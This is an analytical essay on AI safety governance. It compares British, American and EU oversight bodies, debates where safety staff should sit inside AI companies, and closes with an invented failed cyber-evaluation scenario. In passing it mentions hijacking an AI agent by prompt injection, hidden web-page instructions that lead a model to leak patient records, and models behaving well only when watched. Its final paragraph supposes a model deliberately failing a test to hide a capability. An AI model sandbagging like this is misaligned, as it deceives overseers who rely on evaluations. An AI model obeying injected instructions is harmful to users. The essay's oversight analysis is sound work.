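The British institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its budget of about £66 million a year has let it hire researchers from leading AI companies. Being inside a ministry gives it quick access to ministers, but they could also cut its budget or change its purpose without a new law. The American centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the commerce secretary renamed it and told it to concentrate on national security and on helping American industry.

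Voluntary testing can still find real problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. The testers found two new flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. When they combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI itself, they could take over a user's session about half the time. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

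OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate in these cases, because a hijacked agent would harm its customers. Voluntary access is less reliable when a finding would delay a valuable product and the harm would fall on other people. The two bodies can't compel a company to share its models, so a company that dislikes their tests can stop sharing them.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give it their safety frameworks, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in European industry, so it combines the two jobs, regulation and promotion, that Congress separated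 when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Different units do these jobs under the same head. The office hasn't had its full powers long enough to show whether combining the jobs weakens enforcement.

President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton has direct access to the president and to secret information about foreign AI programmes, but he already has a demanding job. The companies' accord with the White House is not legally binding, so Clayton would need other laws, or the president's personal pressure, to make a company do anything. An office that depends on one president's interest may not survive after that interest ends, as happened with the White House pandemic office.

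### One British regulator or many?

Britain's testing institute has no power to regulate, and politicians disagree about who should have that power. In a 2023 white paper, the government left AI to existing regulators. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in banks, and the Information Commissioner's Office with personal data. They would all apply the same five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and a small central government team would look for gaps.

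The main argument for having existing regulators oversee AI is that they already know their fields. A medicines regulator understands what happens when software recommends the wrong dose, and a new AI regulator would have to learn that. Existing regulators also have legal powers, inspectors and long relationships with the firms they oversee. Hospitals that already answer to several regulators would also not welcome another.

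The weakness is that some uses of AI have no obvious regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, pointed out in 2023 that no regulator had full responsibility for recruitment and much of employment. General-purpose models leave a bigger gap, because a bank, a hospital and a recruiter may all use the same model. Each regulator sees one strange error, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the errors have a common cause or whether the developer should have released the model. Small regulators also struggle to hire people who understand the technology. In 2024 the government offered regulators a total of £10 million to improve their skills, less than a sixth of the AI Security Institute's annual budget.

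On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Labour government had said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but the AI update it issued a week before the committee's report listed no such bill.

Some proposals fall between the two positions. A bill that Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced in 2023 and again in 2025 would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps without taking over their work. Four of the regulators have run a joint forum since 2020, but it can't give them orders. Supporters of a single regulator worry most about the models themselves, while defenders of the present system worry most about how hospitals and banks use them. Parliament could largely address both concerns by making one body responsible for developers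 of the most powerful models and leaving the uses to the regulators that already know them.

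## Which precedents apply to AI safety work, and how could its parts be assigned?

Britain's choice between one AI regulator and many depends partly on whether the danger comes from the models or from how people use them. People who write about where AI safety staff should work disagree over the same question. Some would make safety part of the job of everyone who builds AI, some would put specialists in the organisations that use it, and others would copy banks' risk offices and auditors. They all rely on comparisons with older industries, and these comparisons fit some parts of AI safety work much better than others.

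### Is alignment everyone's job?

A few days after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball defended the decision in *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* (2024), arguing that separate safety teams tend to damage healthy organisations. Such teams police their colleagues, so engineers and managers start to see them as opponents and discount even their correct warnings. A small team also has too much to watch in a complex system, and may check compliance with rules while missing the larger danger. Ball thought alignment deserved everyone's attention, and noted that OpenAI had no "Supercapabilities" team because making AI smarter was the whole company's purpose. He still considered some central oversight essential.

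The "Supercapabilities" comparison is weaker than it looks. A company that wants smarter models sets up teams to collect data, run training and manage the chips, rather than relying on general enthusiasm. It also promotes people whose work improves the results. Alignment would be everyone's job in the same sense as capabilities only if it also affected who got promoted.

In both shuttle disasters, the objections came from engineers, and the safety staff were mostly silent. Ball instead writes that investigators found that safety teams had raised the fatal problems and managers had ignored them. The engineers' objections support Ball's view that builders see dangers first, but the Columbia investigators recommended a separate technical authority, which is nearly the opposite of merging safety into the programme.

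A reader commenting on Ball's essay said that Superalignment was always a research project, like Anthropic's team that studies what happens inside models, rather than a watchdog. The reader added that OpenAI had a separate trust and safety team that was closer to internal police. The reader seems right about Superalignment's task. Moving such researchers closer to the products may get their methods adopted, but they might then spend their time on next month's model and neglect the one they expect in three years.

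### Safety staff where people use AI

Some people who work in computer security want to spread safety staff across the hospitals, banks and software firms that use AI. They argue that a model's dangers depend on what people connect it to. A developer can test whether a model gives good medical answers, but it can't see that one hospital has let the model cancel operations. Cloud companies already divide security this way, protecting their own data centres and leaving customers to protect the accounts and software they run there. In 2011, American bank regulators similarly told banks to check any financial model they relied on, including models bought from others.

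This argument is strong for ordinary harms but weak for catastrophic ones. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, one malicious customer is enough to cause a catastrophe, however careful the hospitals are. Only the developer can remove that ability or withhold the model. Many users also have no staff who could test a model, and any tests that users do run go out of date when the developer replaces it. The comparison with computer security works best for monitoring, where developers and users each see things that the other misses. It doesn't help a developer decide who should approve a release.

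### Three lines at an AI company

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett applied the auditors' three lines model to AI companies. The first line would be research and product managers, who would answer to a single executive such as the chief scientist. The second line at large technology companies would be their existing risk management teams, which mostly worry about lawsuits and reputation. Schuett would add the risks from AI to these teams' duties because he fears that a new AI risk team would blur who is responsible. Smaller AI companies usually have no risk management team and would have to create one or give the job to someone. Schuett would generally not give the job to technical safety researchers, who rarely think of themselves as managing the company's risks.

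Internal audit would be the third line. Outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so Schuett thinks they need an ally inside the company. An external auditor could also inform them, but may lack context and sees the company only occasionally. In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers can win the auditors over, and that success depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that isn't working.

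Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines model reduces harm. The evidence he found was only about internal audit. A survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, for instance, found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the managers of audited units may have felt safer even if the audit had not reduced risk.

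Even so, policymakers have taken up much of the scheme. The European Union's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out one arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

- Executives such as the head of research manage the risks that come from their own work.
- At least one other executive, who must not run research or product development, supports and monitors them.
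- Someone such as a head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the system works.
- A board committee oversees all of this.

Mia Glaese, who oversees both research and safety at OpenAI, could not hold the monitoring role under this arrangement, though OpenAI could give it to someone else. Companies that sign the code also promise to give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible.

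*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' governance, or whether the companies followed their own safety frameworks. The White House accord of September 2026 may change that. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from both. The internal team must also make sure the problems it finds are fixed, which makes it more like a second line than an audit department. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method.

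On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim for the board committee to meet by then. A company could meet all these deadlines with an internal team of three people, so compliance will show only that the structure exists.

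### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The people who make a model safe use many of the same methods as the people who make it useful. Ball's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Researchers developed it for alignment, and it then helped make ChatGPT a popular product. Someone who wants to change how a model behaves has to know how to train it, whereas an auditor can check a bank's loans without knowing how to run a bank. For alignment work, this favours integration, or specialists embedded among the builders. It also makes the nuclear and offshore splits weaker precedents for alignment, because the regulators there mostly checked what other people had designed. Even outsiders who only test models need the builders' help. ITPro reports that OpenAI is giving its new assessors saved copies of models from different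 stages of training, source code, and discussions with its engineers.

But safety and product work don't always help each other. Teaching a model to follow instructions helps both, while keeping its reasoning readable to human monitors might mean giving up a faster design. In the multitask model's terms, two kinds of work that help each other can start competing during a single project, and integrating them is riskiest once they do.

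Models also change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a company that audited one model a year would miss about two out of three releases. This is a reason to have testers work alongside each training run. Such rapid change also makes the drug and shuttle precedents weaker, since an approved pill stays the same for decades and NASA flew the same few shuttles for thirty years.

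Separate auditors can still check things that change more slowly. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest and findings about who may decide or overrule slowest. A yearly audit might therefore be enough for the rules on who may decide or overrule. For some companies a year may be too long, given that OpenAI closed three safety teams within 21 months.

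The profession is young too. Schuett expects AI companies will mostly have to teach risk management to AI experts or AI to risk managers. For now, this favours putting the scarce specialists in one unit, where they can learn from each other and build reputations in this work. It also weakens the precedent of Microsoft's embedded security chiefs, because Microsoft could recruit from a field with decades of experience. AI safety training programmes reject most applicants, so the shortage might partly be one of paid jobs, although the rejected applicants might not be able to do the work.

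AI companies face little outside regulation, especially in the United States. Banking supervisors must confirm that a bank's internal audit works and that managers fix the weaknesses it finds, under guidelines from the Bank for International Settlements. A bank executive who ignores the auditors therefore knows that an official may ask why. American AI companies have no equivalent official. An executive order of June 2026 asks for access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

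AI firms lack the supervision that banks have, which makes studies of bank risk offices weaker precedents, because some of a risk chief's influence may have come from the bank's supervisor. NASA is a closer comparison because it largely policed its own launches. Thin regulation also strengthens the case for a safety unit that can go directly to the board, and for outside assessors who can publish their findings. The bank comparison should work better in Europe, where the AI Office has real powers.

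Finally, AI systems now do part of the research. The argument for leaving safety with the builders depends on their understanding what they have built, but a researcher who approved 2,000 lines of an AI agent's code may know little more about it than an outsider would. This favours a central team that monitors what the agents do. It also weakens Microsoft's early security process as a precedent, because that process relied on programmers to think through attacks on code they had written.

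It also makes separation less valuable. If the research and safety departments use the same model to check their work, both may miss the same flaw, even if different people set their budgets. The safety department could use another company's model for some checks, but would have to show a rival its code. But the experiment in which one AI agent acted as a safety lead for a team of others becomes a fairly direct precedent for adding such a lead to every team of agents, which a company could do at little cost.

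### Five tasks before a release

Since the differences favour different arrangements for different kinds of work, a company has to assign each task separately. Take an invented AI company with 600 employees that will release a new model in six weeks. It can use four criteria:

- **Builders' knowledge.** The more a task needs it, the closer its staff should sit to the people who train the model.
- **Conflict with deadlines.** The more a task threatens the launch date, the stronger the case for having someone outside research and products set its staff's pay.
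- **Measurability.** If managers can measure a task well, they can reward it directly, and separation matters less.
- **Frequency.** Daily work can fill full-time jobs. For a decision that comes up three times a year, the company needs a fixed procedure and people who have other duties.

| Task | Builders' knowledge | Conflict with deadlines | Measurability | Frequency | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
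| Alignment training | High | Medium | Low | Daily | Research teams with embedded specialists, plus a small separate research group |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Medium | High | Medium | Every major version | A dedicated testing unit |
| Release decision | Medium | Very high | Very low | A few times a year | The chief executive, with a safety chief who can hold the release for the board |
| Monitoring and incident response | Medium | Low until something goes wrong | Fairly high | Constant, though serious incidents are rare | A central team, with builders on call |
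| Security | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Daily | The existing security department, with deputies in research |

**Alignment training** has to happen where the company trains the model. The safety chief, not the head of research, should decide the embedded specialists' pay and promotions. The small separate group is for problems that no current product needs solved, which was Superalignment's role.

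**Dangerous-capability tests** require some of the knowledge of the researchers who built the model, since an unskilled tester may fail to bring out what it can do. But a bad result can delay the launch, which gives those researchers a reason to test less thoroughly, and it's difficult to tell from a score how much effort the testers made. These reasons favour a separate unit with full access to the model. The researchers should lend it an engineer or two but should not see its final test questions.

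**The release decision** is the hardest to judge afterwards, because a good outcome may reflect luck rather than a good decision. The safety chief should be able to hold a release until a board committee has heard both sides, but should not control the whole decision, because the chief executive has to weigh the benefits of a release as well as the dangers. The committee should have to meet within ten working days because, as with shared authority over drugs, two people who can each say no need a quick way to settle disputes.

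**Monitoring** is easier to measure than the other tasks. The company can plant 20 fake incidents a month and count how many the monitors catch and how quickly. With targets like these, even a product department might do the job reasonably well, though a central team would still be more likely to notice the same odd behaviour in three products. One named person should be responsible for each alert until someone resolves it. The CIA lost track of two hijackers partly because nobody had that duty. Serious incidents are rare, so the builders who would repair the model need regular drills.

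**Security** is the one task for which the company already has an experienced department. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust*, recommend separate but parallel structures for AI security and AI safety within a single risk management function, mainly because the skills differ. Protecting a network requires experts in cryptography and access control, while deciding what counts as harmful behaviour involves other disciplines, including philosophy. But the two problems overlap. An attack that starts as a security problem, such as instructions hidden in a web page that a model reads, may end with the model leaking a patient's records. The security and safety chiefs should therefore share one list of incidents.

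### Where people would disagree

Ball would probably want the testers inside research as well, where they would hear about problems sooner. Whether he is right depends on how much testing conflicts with deadlines at that company. If its researchers get promoted for finding dangers in their own models, moving the testers would do little harm.

A larger disagreement is about what AI models learn from training, and studies of banks or space agencies cannot settle it. Someone who fears that models will learn to behave well only while people are watching would consider the results of alignment training almost impossible to measure, and would want the separate research group to be much bigger. Someone who thinks that models mostly do what their training rewards would put nearly all the alignment researchers on the teams that build the models.

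Schuett's plan to widen the duties of an existing risk team is more attractive at a company as large as Google than at a smaller one, because the team already knows whom to call and has the board's attention. A company with 30 employees can't fill all these roles. It might appoint one safety lead who can go directly to a director, and pay outsiders to do the tests. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has lighter terms for smaller companies, which can give oversight to a single board member.

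People will also disagree about the safety chief's hold on releases. Some would let her block a release permanently, since the chief executive has too much to gain from going ahead. But she would probably block too much, because the public would blame her for an attack and hardly ever for withholding a useful model. Others would make the hold advisory, which would let her do little more than object in writing.

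### A failed evaluation

Twelve days before the launch, the testing unit asks the model to break into a simulated company network. Under the company's safety framework, the model needs extra safeguards if it succeeds in more than 20% of attempts. It succeeds in six of 20 attempts, or 30%, so it needs the extra safeguards.

The testers tell the head of research, the safety chief and the security department at the same time. The safety chief holds the release. She also stops employees from using the model with any tool that can reach the internet, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous inside the company too. The head of research says the test was faulty, and she is partly right. Her engineers read the records and find that in two of the successful attempts, the testers had accidentally left a password in a file.

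That leaves four successes in 18 attempts, or 22%, but 18 attempts are too few to tell much. A model with a true success rate of 10% would get at least four successes about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of 30% would score below the limit about one time in six. The testers fix the mistake and run 200 more attempts over the weekend. The model succeeds in 56 of them, or 28%, which is too far above the limit to be due to chance.

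The engineers need three weeks to add safeguards. The chief executive has promised customers a date and wants to release the model to 50 trusted companies on that date. The safety chief objects, so the board committee meets. The committee could reasonably decide either way, but it has to hear both arguments and decide openly. Once the safeguards are ready, the testers use new tasks, because the engineers have seen the old ones.

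If the testers had worked for the head of research, she could have dismissed the first result as a faulty test, and people outside her department might never have heard about the other four successes. If they had worked in a distant department with no help from engineers, they would have reported 30% to the board and lost credibility when someone found the password. The arrangement works better than either, but it depends on part-time directors who have to trust what each side tells them. An internal auditor or outside assessor could at least tell the directors whether the testers had enough access and time.

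The arrangement also depends on the test producing a worrying result. If the model had recognised the exercise and deliberately failed it, it would have scored zero out of 20, and the safety chief would have had no reason to hold the release. The researchers in the small separate group would be the most likely to discover the deception, if they still had the time and computing power to look for it.
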